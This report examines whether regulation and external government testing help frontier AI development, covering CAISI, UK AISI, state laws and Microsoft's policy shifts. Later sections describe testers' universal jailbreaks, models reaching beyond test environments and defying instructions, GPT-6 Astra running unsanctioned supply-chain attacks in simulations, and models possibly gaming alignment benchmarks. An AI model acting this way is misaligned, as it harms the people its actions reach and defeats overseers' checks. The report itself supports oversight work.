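# Whether regulation and external testing help or hinder frontier AI development

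## Frontier models, external testing and what counts as help or hindrance

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, summarize a contract and answer questions about chemistry, so nobody can list in advance everything that people will do with it. A few companies train such models, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and people in policy debates usually call these companies "developers". Since 2023 governments in the United States, Britain and the European Union have set up bodies to examine frontier models and have written rules for their developers. In May 2026 Microsoft joined the developers that let American and British officials test their models. People disagree about whether such scrutiny helps or hinders frontier AI development, partly because they mean different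 things by "regulation", "testing" and "development".

### Where the frontier lies

Lawmakers need a more precise definition of frontier models than "most capable". The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) describes lawmakers' target as a few models that could pose unusually serious risks, such as mass casualties. A broad definition burdens fairly harmless models, as the Center notes, while a narrow one leaves out models that the law should cover.

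California's law covers models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to AlgeriaTech's *Three Laws, Three Philosophies*. Ten thousand chips that each perform a thousand trillion operations a second would have to run nonstop for about 116 days to reach that threshold. With this measure, a developer knows before training starts whether the law will apply. But the number of operations is an imperfect measure of a model's abilities, because developers get the same abilities from fewer operations as training methods improve. A new model just under the threshold may therefore be more capable (and more dangerous) than an older one above it.

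The White House took a different approach in June 2026. Under the executive order in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), officials assess a model's hacking ability through a classified process, and the director of the National Security Agency decides whether it is a "covered frontier model". This definition tracks one particular danger more closely, but a developer has to ask the government whether its model is covered. A model can therefore count as a frontier model under California's definition but not the federal one, or vice versa.

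### What a pre-release test involves

In external testing, people who do not work for a model's developer examine the model. Pre-release testing happens before the developer releases the model to the public. The developer gives the testers access, and the testers give the model tasks they can score, then report back. A task might be to break into a mock company network or to guide a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure.

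To find out what a model can do, testers need a version without its safeguards, which are the measures that stop it from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse or filtering its answers. Developers frequently give such stripped-back versions to the US government's testing center, as Soni reported for Reuters in *Microsoft, xAI and Google will share AI models with US government*. Testers also want to know how well the safeguards work in the version that customers will use. A safeguard can fail by letting harmful help through or by blocking a harmless request, which is a false positive.

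Some tests look for behavior that nobody requested. Such testing became more pressing in 2026, when Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments. Mascellino (2026) recounts these incidents in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

An audit examines the company rather than the model. The auditor checks whether the company ran the tests it promised, whether its monitoring works, and whether anyone fixed the problems that the monitoring found. A company could pass an audit while its model has a serious undiscovered flaw that a tester could find.

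### Who does the testing

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. It made its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2024. At that time, according to Insurance Journal, it concentrated on tests, definitions and voluntary safety standards. The Trump administration renamed it and shifted its focus toward national security. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, amid alarm over the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

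Outsiders learn rather little from this work. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out some frontier developers. In November 2026 an Associated Press story, which ran as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), described CAISI as a tiny division that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to another AP story, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). By then CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, although most writing about it uses the older name. The lack of public information makes the effects of testing harder to weigh, because much of the public evidence about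 CAISI's pre-release tests comes from the center's own brief statements and from the companies whose models it tested.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the British counterpart. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. It too works by agreement with developers, and it has kept publishing. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reports that the institute issued technical guidance in October 2026 on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate frontier models.

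Private evaluators do similar work. One of the best known is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that split off from the Alignment Research Center in 2023. Its main reputation is for measuring how long a task an AI agent can finish on its own. Government testers can draw on classified knowledge of weapons or hacking that a nonprofit will struggle to get. A private group doesn't answer to a minister or president, but it usually depends on the developer's goodwill for access.

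### From voluntary tests to licensing

Oversight of frontier models ranges from arrangements a developer can leave to requirements that it get permission before releasing a model.

In voluntary testing, the lightest kind, the developer decides whether to take part and what to do about the findings. The CAISI and AISI agreements work this way, and so, on paper, does Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the framework it provides for, developers may give the government access to covered frontier models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners". Those partners are early users, such as operators of critical infrastructure, so the 30 days end with a limited release, not the public launch. The order explicitly states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance. Officials completed the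 framework by the 1 August deadline, as Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported, and expected it to resemble the evaluations already under way. More than a month later, the text was still not public, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A developer that missed the official briefing would have had to decide whether to take part without being able to read the framework.

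The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is also voluntary, but it concerns the companies' internal arrangements more than early access for government. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed it on 29 September 2026; Microsoft did not. Mascellino lists its four layers: controls that monitor models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as industry self-regulation that leaves room for later laws.

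*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets out the dates the signatories accepted in December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to have an internal safety team, an outside auditor and a published timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee review by the same day. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

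It is also unclear what the auditors will audit, because the sources describe three different jobs. According to Mascellino, they assess whether the company's controls work. According to Reuters, in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), they assess whether the AI systems work as their designers intended. Under the December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they "monitor model safety". Only the first of these jobs is an audit in the ordinary sense.

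A legal duty to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how a developer identifies and handles serious risks, goes further than voluntary arrangements. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is the model. It requires developers to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures, report incidents and protect whistleblowers (Center Forward, 2026). The law concerns "catastrophic risk", which The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* describes as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to AlgeriaTech, and those with revenue above $500 million have extra duties, according to Master of Something's *The AI Regulation Map*.

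SB 53 is based on the view that officials do not yet know enough to write detailed rules but cannot safely wait until they do. The state therefore trusts developers to design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies some power to check it. Ziosi (2026) describes this reasoning in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because prescriptive rules cannot keep up with the technology.

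New York enacted its RAISE Act in December 2025. The original act differed from California's law in its definitions, duties and penalties, but a March 2026 amendment brought the two laws close together, as IAPP's *The new frontier* explains. Other states have considered similar bills, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus around published frameworks.

Mandatory audits go further, because someone outside the company must check its practices. Illinois introduced them with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, reports that no other US jurisdiction requires independent audits of AI developers' safety practices, and it treats the three state laws as a coordinated set. All three let a developer meet certain duties by complying with substantially equivalent federal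 standards, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) notes, although Congress has not yet passed a comprehensive framework.

Mandatory testing without a veto is heavier still. The nearest example is the European Union's AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Developers must document their models, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. For models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 training operations (a tenth of California's figure), they must also run evaluations and adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. Developers do the testing themselves, and no official has to approve a model before launch. The European Commission can later fine the developer or, in extreme cases, order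 the model withdrawn.

Under licensing, a developer may not release a model until a government approves it. No US law requires this for frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom's November 2026 proposal for California would come closer than existing state law, with emergency shutdown powers, baseline safety standards and mandatory third-party oversight (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*).

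But regulation can be more burdensome in practice than the written rules suggest. In early June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic cut off foreign access to two of its top models. Anthropic disputed the order but took the models offline. Later that month, OpenAI initially released GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the government had cleared. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this step voluntary, while Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, saw an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Ball has a point, because a developer that has just watched a rival lose access to its own market may not feel free to refuse a request.

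These differences limit what evidence about one form of oversight can tell us about another. Developers who volunteer for testing may hand over models without safeguards precisely because the testers' findings can't block a launch. If the same testers had a veto, developers would have a reason to show them less, and the tests might find fewer faults. Similarly, long delays in drug licensing tell us little about the effects of a duty to publish a safety framework, because developers don't have to wait for the framework to be approved. And if SB 53 turns out to burden large developers little, an obvious explanation is that much of the law requires what major companies already claimed to do, as Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* observes. Compulsory audits or tests might require much more.

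### Four meanings of "development"

People who say that oversight helps or hinders AI development may mean different things by "development". Some may mean the quality and safety of the systems, including how well a model does what its users want, how rarely it fails and how hard it is to misuse. Others may mean how quickly research produces more capable models. A sales director is more likely to mean the release and sale of products, while a competition lawyer is more likely to mean the number of firms able to compete.

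Regulation and external testing can easily affect sales, research and competition differently. A developer can use a finished model for research before releasing it, so a month's delay in sales need not delay research by a month. The number of competitors depends heavily on compliance cost, the money and staff time a firm spends to meet a rule. A sum that Google would hardly notice might keep a start-up out of the market. For this reason, some critics suspect regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape rules to suit themselves, often at the expense of rivals.

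Outside testers might find a way of phrasing requests that makes a new model write working attack code, leading the developer to retrain the model, add a filter and launch a month late. The model would be safer, but sales would start a month later, and if a rival launched in the gap, the developer would lose some customers permanently. Research on the next model might continue unaffected, unless it needed the engineers who were repairing this one. A crude filter would also make the model less useful by blocking harmless requests, such as a teacher's request for examples for a computer security class. If the test were compulsory and cost every developer the same, a large developer would pay, but a firm of thirty people might decide not to train a frontier model at all.

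People who agree on what "development" means may still disagree about what hinders it. Some want pacing, which means deliberately slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up. Basu describes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as the industry's most prominent advocate of pacing. In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by The Straits Times, 55% of respondents said it would be good to slow AI development. People who hold this view might see a test that delayed research by a month as a benefit.

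## What Microsoft has claimed about government scrutiny

Microsoft has supported regulation since 2023, mostly on grounds other than its benefits to frontier development. It did not argue for regulation in its announcement that CAISI and AISI would test its models, but the trade press reported that the company welcomed regulation. TahawulTech's *Microsoft, Google and xAI look to address AI regulation*, a summary of a Mobile World Live story, said Microsoft had claimed that regulation "would be a boon for development of frontier systems", which is a broader claim than the one in Microsoft's announcement.

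### The May 2026 announcement

Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, wrote *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, an announcement listed under 5 May 2026 on the company's *responsible AI* page. She argues that "well-constructed tests" help Microsoft understand whether its systems work as intended and deliver the benefits it designed them for. She says tests also help the company stay ahead of dangers that emerge once people start using a system, such as AI-driven cyberattacks.

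Microsoft already runs many tests of its own, but Crampton argues that a company can't test for national security and large-scale public safety risks without governments, because the necessary expertise is "uniquely held" by bodies like CAISI and AISI and the agencies they work with. She promises Microsoft will use what it learns when it designs, tests and deploys its systems, so that customers get safer and more secure products.

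Much of the planned work is on testing methods. In the United States, Microsoft plans to work with CAISI and its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, on adversarial assessments, in which testers try to provoke misuse, failures and unexpected behavior. Crampton compares this to checking whether airbags and brakes work in a dangerous driving situation. The partners also want shared datasets and procedures so that one team can reproduce another's results. In Britain, Microsoft and AISI plan to study how to measure dangerous abilities and the strength of safeguards, and how chatbots interact with users in sensitive contexts. If this research succeeds, much of the benefit will come with later models.

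Crampton does not mention regulation. The agreements are voluntary, and a company can sincerely welcome a test whose results it is free to ignore while opposing one that could stop a launch. The "boon" in the trade-press summary is therefore a conclusion about law drawn from a statement about testing.

The announcement also contains no measurements. Crampton doesn't name any fault that government testers found in a Microsoft model, or compare models they tested with models they didn't. Results would be unlikely on the day a company signs new agreements, but she calls the partnerships "new and expanded", which suggests some earlier cooperation. She promises that Microsoft will share what it learns.

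### What the claim assumes

Crampton's argument needs four premises, which she does not set out separately:

1. Government testers know things that Microsoft does not.
2. Their tests reveal faults that Microsoft's own tests would miss.
3. Microsoft fixes those faults.
4. Customers have more confidence in its products as a result.

Government testers' classified knowledge supports the first premise, and OpenAI evidently valued it: in 2025 it asked for classified threat intelligence as part of any cooperation with federal testers. But knowing about threats doesn't imply knowing about models. Reuters' *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, urged the US government to hire more people with AI safety expertise to carry out tests, which suggests that it doesn't have enough of them. The government also learns about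 threats from companies. Reuters describes a National Security Agency warning that discoveries by leading AI companies threatened the cryptographic systems that protect sensitive information, a danger the companies themselves had found.

There is fairly good evidence that outside testers find vulnerabilities in AI systems. AISI's 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, as quoted by TahawulTech, describes vulnerabilities in every system the institute tested, although the best-protected ones took longer and more sophisticated attacks to break for some types of malicious request. This doesn't show how many of those vulnerabilities the developers had already found. Microsoft's claim depends on that number, because a government test that only repeats the company's own results adds cost without providing new information.

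The evidence is worse when the possible fault is a model that works against its users. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developer wants, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the model to do well on the benchmark. A government tester using the same benchmarks would have the same problem. The word "well-constructed" is therefore an important qualifier in Crampton's sentence, because nobody yet knows how to construct tests for some of the most serious risks.

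Crampton promises repairs, but the agreement is voluntary, so Microsoft decides whether to keep that promise. Other developers have sometimes accepted delays to make repairs. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing down reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, to improve safety after their models misbehaved in 2026. But they were responding to a wave of incidents that were widely discussed in the industry, and a confidential note from a government tester might not have the same effect. The best evidence on whether testing leads to repairs would be records that match particular findings to particular changes in a model.

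Crampton gives no evidence about customers either. Buyers who can't see the test results might still be reassured that tests took place, but they would be equally reassured whether the model did well or badly. By December, Smith was telling Reuters that self-regulation "seldom sustains public trust" as a technology becomes more powerful and dangerous. Testing by a government body goes further than self-regulation, but it shares one of its weaknesses as long as the company can withdraw. To support the premise, Microsoft would need evidence, such as purchasing decisions or surveys, that distinguishes confidence in tested models from confidence in the Microsoft brand.

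If all four premises are true, government testing improves the quality and safety of Microsoft's systems, and it may help sales by reassuring customers. The premises don't show how testing affects the pace of research or the number of firms able to compete, and Crampton doesn't weigh the benefits against the staff time testing might require or the delay it might cause. Even if the argument is sound, "a boon for development" is too broad a description of it.

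### Smith's earlier case for licensing

Microsoft was asking for much heavier regulation three years before it signed the agreements. In Washington in May 2023, Smith presented a "blueprint" for governing AI that included new regulations and licensing for powerful foundation models, according to GeekWire. Foundation models are general-purpose models on which other companies build products. He also wanted a new government agency to write the rules and oversee the licenses.

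He repeated the case to a Senate subcommittee that September. His written testimony, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly* (Smith, 2023), supported a proposal by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley for licensing under an independent oversight body. He thought the proposal could both protect the public and advance innovation, but admitted that many important details remained to be worked out.

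Smith's main historical example was the elevator. People worried that a cable might snap, Elisha Otis invented a brake that would catch the falling car, and city building codes soon required such brakes. Now people ride elevators without worrying. Smith wanted similar "safety brakes" for AI that controls critical infrastructure, such as the power grid. Developers would have to build in a way to shut the system down, and operators would have to test it regularly and prove they could use it.

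The example shows how a safety rule can help an industry by making people willing to use its product. But the comparison is limited, because Otis had a working brake before any city required one, so the rule spread a known remedy. A law requiring developers to prevent a model from undermining human control would have to wait for a remedy, or at least for a reliable way to measure the problem.

Smith's other argument for responsible adoption was that countries often gain more from using a technology widely than from inventing it. He told the senators that Germany invented the printing press, but that the Dutch and English embraced it and later led in commerce. This may be a good reason to care about adoption, but it isn't evidence about regulation, because Smith didn't connect the spread of printing to safety rules.

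Under the 2023 plan, Microsoft would also have needed a license as a cloud provider. AI systems that control designated infrastructure would have had to run in licensed data centers, and developers of highly capable models would have had to use licensed clouds. Microsoft would have gained a market closed to unlicensed rivals, so its support is weak evidence that licensing would help development in general.

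Given this history, the voluntary agreements of May 2026 seem to reflect the kind of testing then available rather than a change of mind. In July, after the government had intervened against Anthropic and asked OpenAI to stagger a release, Smith complained to Fortune that "without rules, businesses can't plan", according to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s Brad Smith* (2026).

### What the December 2026 plan would require

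On 8 December 2026 Microsoft published a long policy paper, *AI safety can't wait*, and Smith published a post with the same title. Smith (2026) gives far more urgent reasons than before, writing that AI systems had defied instructions that year and that AI-enabled cyberattacks had taken down services. He wants Congress to pass a bipartisan safety law in the first half of 2027.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) chiefly proposes compulsory government testing of models at the "true frontier" before release. Developers would continue to test their own models, and qualified private evaluators would examine them too, with more outside scrutiny as the risk grows. Governments would concentrate on the most consequential risks. The paper justifies their involvement partly as Crampton did in May, by arguing that these models may have new abilities, that people understand the risks less well,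 and that government expertise and sensitive data are especially valuable. But it also says governments should invest in expertise and secure facilities, and build on the methods that industry already uses. Microsoft thus thinks that officials can contribute but are not ready to do the job alone.

According to Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Laws Must Pass by 2027, Microsoft Urges*, if testing led the government to consider a model too dangerous, it could halt or delay the model until the developer met its safety requirements. Officials would begin by asking for more information, tests, safeguards or monitoring, and could then restrict the developer's computing power or put a capability under stronger public control.

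Smith cites the government's June action against Anthropic to explain why a new power is necessary. In Focal News' *Microsoft Urges Federal AI Oversight, Warning Tech Is 'Evading Human Control'* (2026), he says officials used export controls because they had no other means of acting. He wants any decision to halt a model to follow a transparent process and be subject to court review. It is less clear who would make that decision. Focal News reports that he wants a new federal agency, while Reuters reports only that he wants Congress to empower an agency in the executive branch. Mills notes that Microsoft has not named one.

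This proposal is close to licensing, except that the developer would not need the government's approval. As Mills describes the plan, the developer must submit a model for testing, and the government may then block its release. The difference might be small in practice. If the law bars release until officials have finished testing, a slow or understaffed agency could hold up a model without finding anything wrong with it. Smith's own comparisons suggest an approval system. He cites the Food and Drug Administration, which approves drugs before companies may sell them, and aircraft certification.

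The plan also covers research, which none of the May agreements did. Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law* that Smith wants to keep private companies from building AI applications to break encryption. He also wants to keep them from pursuing autonomous recursive self-improvement with unlimited computing power, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors without meaningful human oversight. Smith writes that lawmakers should also consider limiting the computing power that private companies use at the absolute frontier, and he told CNBC that such computing might belong in a national laboratory by 2029 or 2030.

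The paper is more cautious about these limits than Smith, its chief advocate. Its summary calls for an "evidence-based conversation" about whether to place the most dangerous capabilities off limits. It also calls for graduated boundaries on autonomous AI research that would still allow human-directed research with AI assistance. Giella (2026), in *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves*, quotes Smith as calling it "imperative" that governments put dangerous capabilities off limits.

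Other duties would fall on companies that don't train frontier models. Cloud providers would have to check the identity of customers who buy frontier-scale computing power or get special access to risky capabilities, and find out who ultimately controls them. Microsoft compares this to the money laundering checks that banks adopted after the September 11 attacks, and Mills points out that Microsoft would have to carry out the AI checks itself. The paper also proposes that each AI agent have an accountable owner and permissions limited to its task. High-consequence systems would need a brake outside the model that can pause or terminate it, an idea that goes back to the 2023 testimony. Countries would recognize one another's tests where the methods were equivalent, which could spare developers from repeating the same test in several places.

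The testing duty exempts models below the frontier and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to Constantin, Microsoft wants to spare smaller developers rules that they can't meet. That is a sensible reason to exempt a small company's small model, but a weaker one to exempt every open-weight model, since large companies release some of them. A government also can't effectively recall an open-weight model after thousands of people have copied it, so testing before release seems more valuable for these models than for those that stay on their developers' servers.

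Microsoft's paper proposes preparing for the danger from less advanced models by repairing vulnerable software and strengthening critical infrastructure in the time between a breakthrough at the frontier and its spread to other models. This plan depends on open-weight models staying behind the frontier. If one reached it first, there would be no time to prepare, and the exemption would cover the kind of model the testing rule is meant to catch.

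The main argument in the December case is that the public needs protection and that no company can provide it alone. Little of the case concerns whether scrutiny makes a developer's models better, though Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, does say that strong governance would "enable responsible acceleration", and Smith credits common safety standards with making air travel safe and affordable. The proposed limits on computing power and autonomous research would deliberately slow some research. A delayed launch would lose the developer sales, but Microsoft evidently thinks the delay is worth it when a model is dangerous enough. One can accept all of this without believing that regulation helps frontier development.

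### Where other developers stand

Most of the large developers set out their positions in March 2025, when the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI Action Plan. Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump* quotes the submissions. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to assess any powerful system quickly, and said that developers should have to test for critical national security risks if there was evidence of them. Google complained that policymakers had paid too much attention to risks and too little to the harm done by misguided regulation. It asked for voluntary evaluations, a federal law that would override state rules on frontier models, and an international norm that all countries accept tests by a developer's home government.

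OpenAI repeatedly stressed that cooperation should be voluntary. In return for working with federal testers, it wanted protection from liability and from state laws on frontier model security. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, suggested that a "reimagined" US AI Safety Institute could run the tests. On this view, much of the value of testing to a developer came from the legal protection that accompanied it.

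OpenAI's position had changed a lot by the end of 2026. According to Giella, it had joined others in calling for mandatory self-reporting, independent testing and incident reporting, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had proposed "evolving limits" on how far superintelligence exceeds human intelligence. OpenAI remained more cautious than Anthropic about letting the government block a model. Anthropic now supports mandatory testing without the condition it attached in 2025, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out principles for legislation that go further than Smith's. When Smith published his plan, Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, welcomed it and said there was a growing consensus for mandatory testing.

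Google's public steps in 2026, the CAISI agreement and the White House accord, have both been voluntary. Some observers would be content with voluntary steps alone. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, discusses a voluntary commitment that the White House and leading developers released that autumn. Londono sees it as a path toward self-regulation and in many ways a positive step.

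Microsoft's plan caused a stir partly because it came from a Big Tech company. Goldman (2026), in *Microsoft calls for urgent action to legally restrict AI before a 'crisis'*, calls it the most urgent plea yet from such a company and a marked change of tone. The tone did change, but Reuters is right to connect the request for a powerful regulator with what Smith said in 2023. The suggestion that some frontier work should not be in private hands at all is newer.

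Developers know more than anyone else about how testing affects their work, so their statements deserve some weight as evidence, but they also write for an audience. When critics attacked OpenAI's 2025 submission, an employee known as Roon defended it by saying the company was "crafting their communication to the audience". Microsoft's paper came out just before Smith was to meet members of the newly elected Congress. A company's support for mandatory testing shows that it expects to be able to operate under the rule, or thinks it wise to say so. None of these statements includes data on whether the rule would improve the company's models.

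### The charge of double standards

Endicott (2026) criticizes the December plan in *Microsoft spent years fueling the AI fire*, published on the technology site Windows Central. Endicott accuses Microsoft of not following the rules it had just pitched to Congress, finds "glaring double standards" in its five proposals, and suspects it of "pulling up the ladder" on smaller rivals.

The first accusation in Endicott's article has some outside support. Giella notes that Smith praised the White House accord even though Microsoft was not among the initial signatories. Microsoft was recommending tougher rules for the industry without having joined the industry's main voluntary arrangement.

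Microsoft does not appear to have answered Endicott directly, but parts of its paper could serve as a reply. Three of its four parts include an account of the company's own work on testing, preventing misuse and responding to incidents. A company can also ask for a law before meeting all of its requirements without being inconsistent. If it delays its models for extra tests, it may lose customers to rivals that don't, and a common rule removes that disadvantage. Smith makes a similar point when he says that the industry has created a system that no one within it controls.

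The exemptions weaken the accusation about smaller rivals, since a start-up with a model below the frontier would escape the testing duty. But the rule would apply only at the "true frontier", and Microsoft might still benefit depending on where officials draw that line. If it covered only the best two or three models, and none of those were Microsoft's, the company would have asked Congress for a test that only its competitors had to take.

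## How outside testers find faults and what developers change

Microsoft promised in May 2026 that government testing would make its products safer, but had no findings to report. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with the same two government bodies, US CAISI and UK AISI, for longer. On 12 September 2025, both companies described faults that the testers had found, in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). These accounts are among the best public evidence on whether testing leads to repairs. AISI's own research provides further evidence, as do later system cards, in which developers describe their tests of a new model.

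In a full round of testing, the developer gives outside testers access to a model. The testers try to draw out dangerous abilities or defeat the safeguards, and privately report what worked. The developer then makes changes in response and lets them try again. A round can easily end early, because the developer may decide a fault isn't worth fixing, or release the model before anyone has checked the fix.

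### What the testers receive

An ordinary user who attacks a chatbot sees little more than whether it answers. If it doesn't, the user can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the response, and may be banned after too many attempts.

Government testers get much more access. Anthropic gave CAISI and AISI early versions of its classifiers, which are automated filters that check for attempts to misuse a model. It also supplied models with protection ranging from none to full, and showed the testers how the classifiers scored each attempt so they could tell whether an attack was getting closer to success. OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards, its internal rules on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off account bans and let AISI disable some safeguards to probe others.

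This access saves expert time, but it makes the results harder to interpret. OpenAI points out that AISI found some failures that malicious users without such access would have had much more trouble finding. Those failures may be less urgent than they look, but they are still worth fixing because real attackers are numerous and can take their time.

Outsiders also have no stake in the launch date. AISI's work with OpenAI began in May 2025 and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, so it wasn't tied to a single release. But the developer still decides how much outsiders see. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues note in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that access to non-public information usually depends on individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can strongly influence the timing and scope of outside assessments, and whether anyone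 publishes the results.

### Drawing out dangerous abilities

To find out what a model can do, testers have to experiment with the instructions, tools and other software around it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two weeks of such experiments on one leading model, which raised its score on a set of hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. Testers who skipped this work would have underestimated the model's hacking ability.

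Test results also depend on the computing budget. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the model's performance on AISI's hacking tests was still improving at the limits AISI had set. In one of ten attempts, GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI thought the model might be able to attack a small, poorly defended network on its own once it had a way in, but noted that the simulation lacked many defenses that real networks have.

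By December 2026, AISI had built a harder network without deliberately planting a way to compromise it. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the test, which both models passed with their safeguards disabled.

A developer learns from results like these how strong its safeguards need to be and which customers should have access to the model's hacking ability. Removing that ability, as if it were a fault, would make the product worse, because companies that defend software want a model that can find holes in it. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI reserved some advanced hacking help for verified users such as security teams. It designed these safeguards partly around capability tests, but it had also run its own, so it is hard to say how much AISI's contributed.

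Governments' classified knowledge is most obviously useful in nuclear security, because companies can't lawfully learn much of what they would need to judge whether a model's answer is dangerous. The US National Nuclear Security Administration went beyond testing and helped Anthropic develop a classifier to detect nuclear misuse, which Anthropic has used on conversations with its Claude models. Anthropic, judging its own classifier, said early data suggested that it worked well.

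Some tests concern what a model does without being asked. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public, AISI tested in simulated hacking evaluations whether the model would attack anything outside the task. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that it did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, describes the model creating fake identities and putting malicious code into simulated open-source projects. AISI had turned off the classifiers that should block such attacks, so the 29.2% measures what the model attempts, and the rate in public use should be lower. AISI reports no fix in its summary. Such a tendency is harder to fix than a gap in a filter, because the developer has to change the model's training or rely on the classifiers to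 catch every attempt.

### From a private report to a repair

The quickest documented repair was to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer and visits websites for its user. CAISI studied an early version and later tested the released one by attacking it. CAISI found two new security flaws that, under certain circumstances, could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonate the user on other websites.

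CAISI first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. After further work, its team, which included specialists in conventional software security and AI agents, developed an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI reports that it fixed the problem within one business day, but doesn't say whether CAISI tried the attack again after the fix.

CAISI and AISI tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and found weaknesses both before and after release. Anthropic patched some of them. One universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many different harmful requests, exposed such a general weakness that the company redesigned the safeguard's structure instead of blocking only that attack. Anthropic was still using another universal jailbreak, found recently, to improve its defenses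 when it published its account of the testing.

Because the testers received successive versions, they could see whether earlier weaknesses remained. But Anthropic doesn't report how often attacks succeeded before and after its changes, so readers can't tell how serious each weakness was or how much each change helped.

The process went furthest in AISI's work on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. AISI attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again, with the teams meeting about once a week. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed how it configured its products, corrected how it enforced its policies and trained some classifiers further.

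OpenAI reports that AISI judged the whole system substantially stronger on retesting, but doesn't put a number on the improvement. Universal attacks were still possible near the end of the work, but they required sophisticated techniques, and developing them set off many warnings. OpenAI would probably have noticed and eventually banned a real attacker who tried the same thing.

Repairs after release don't help much with open-weight models, because, as AISI notes, other people host them and can cheaply remove their trained refusals.

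### When the retest fails to happen

With GPT-5.5, AISI needed six hours of expert work to develop a universal jailbreak that got harmful answers to every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. But the version it gave AISI had a configuration problem, so AISI couldn't verify that the final safeguards worked.

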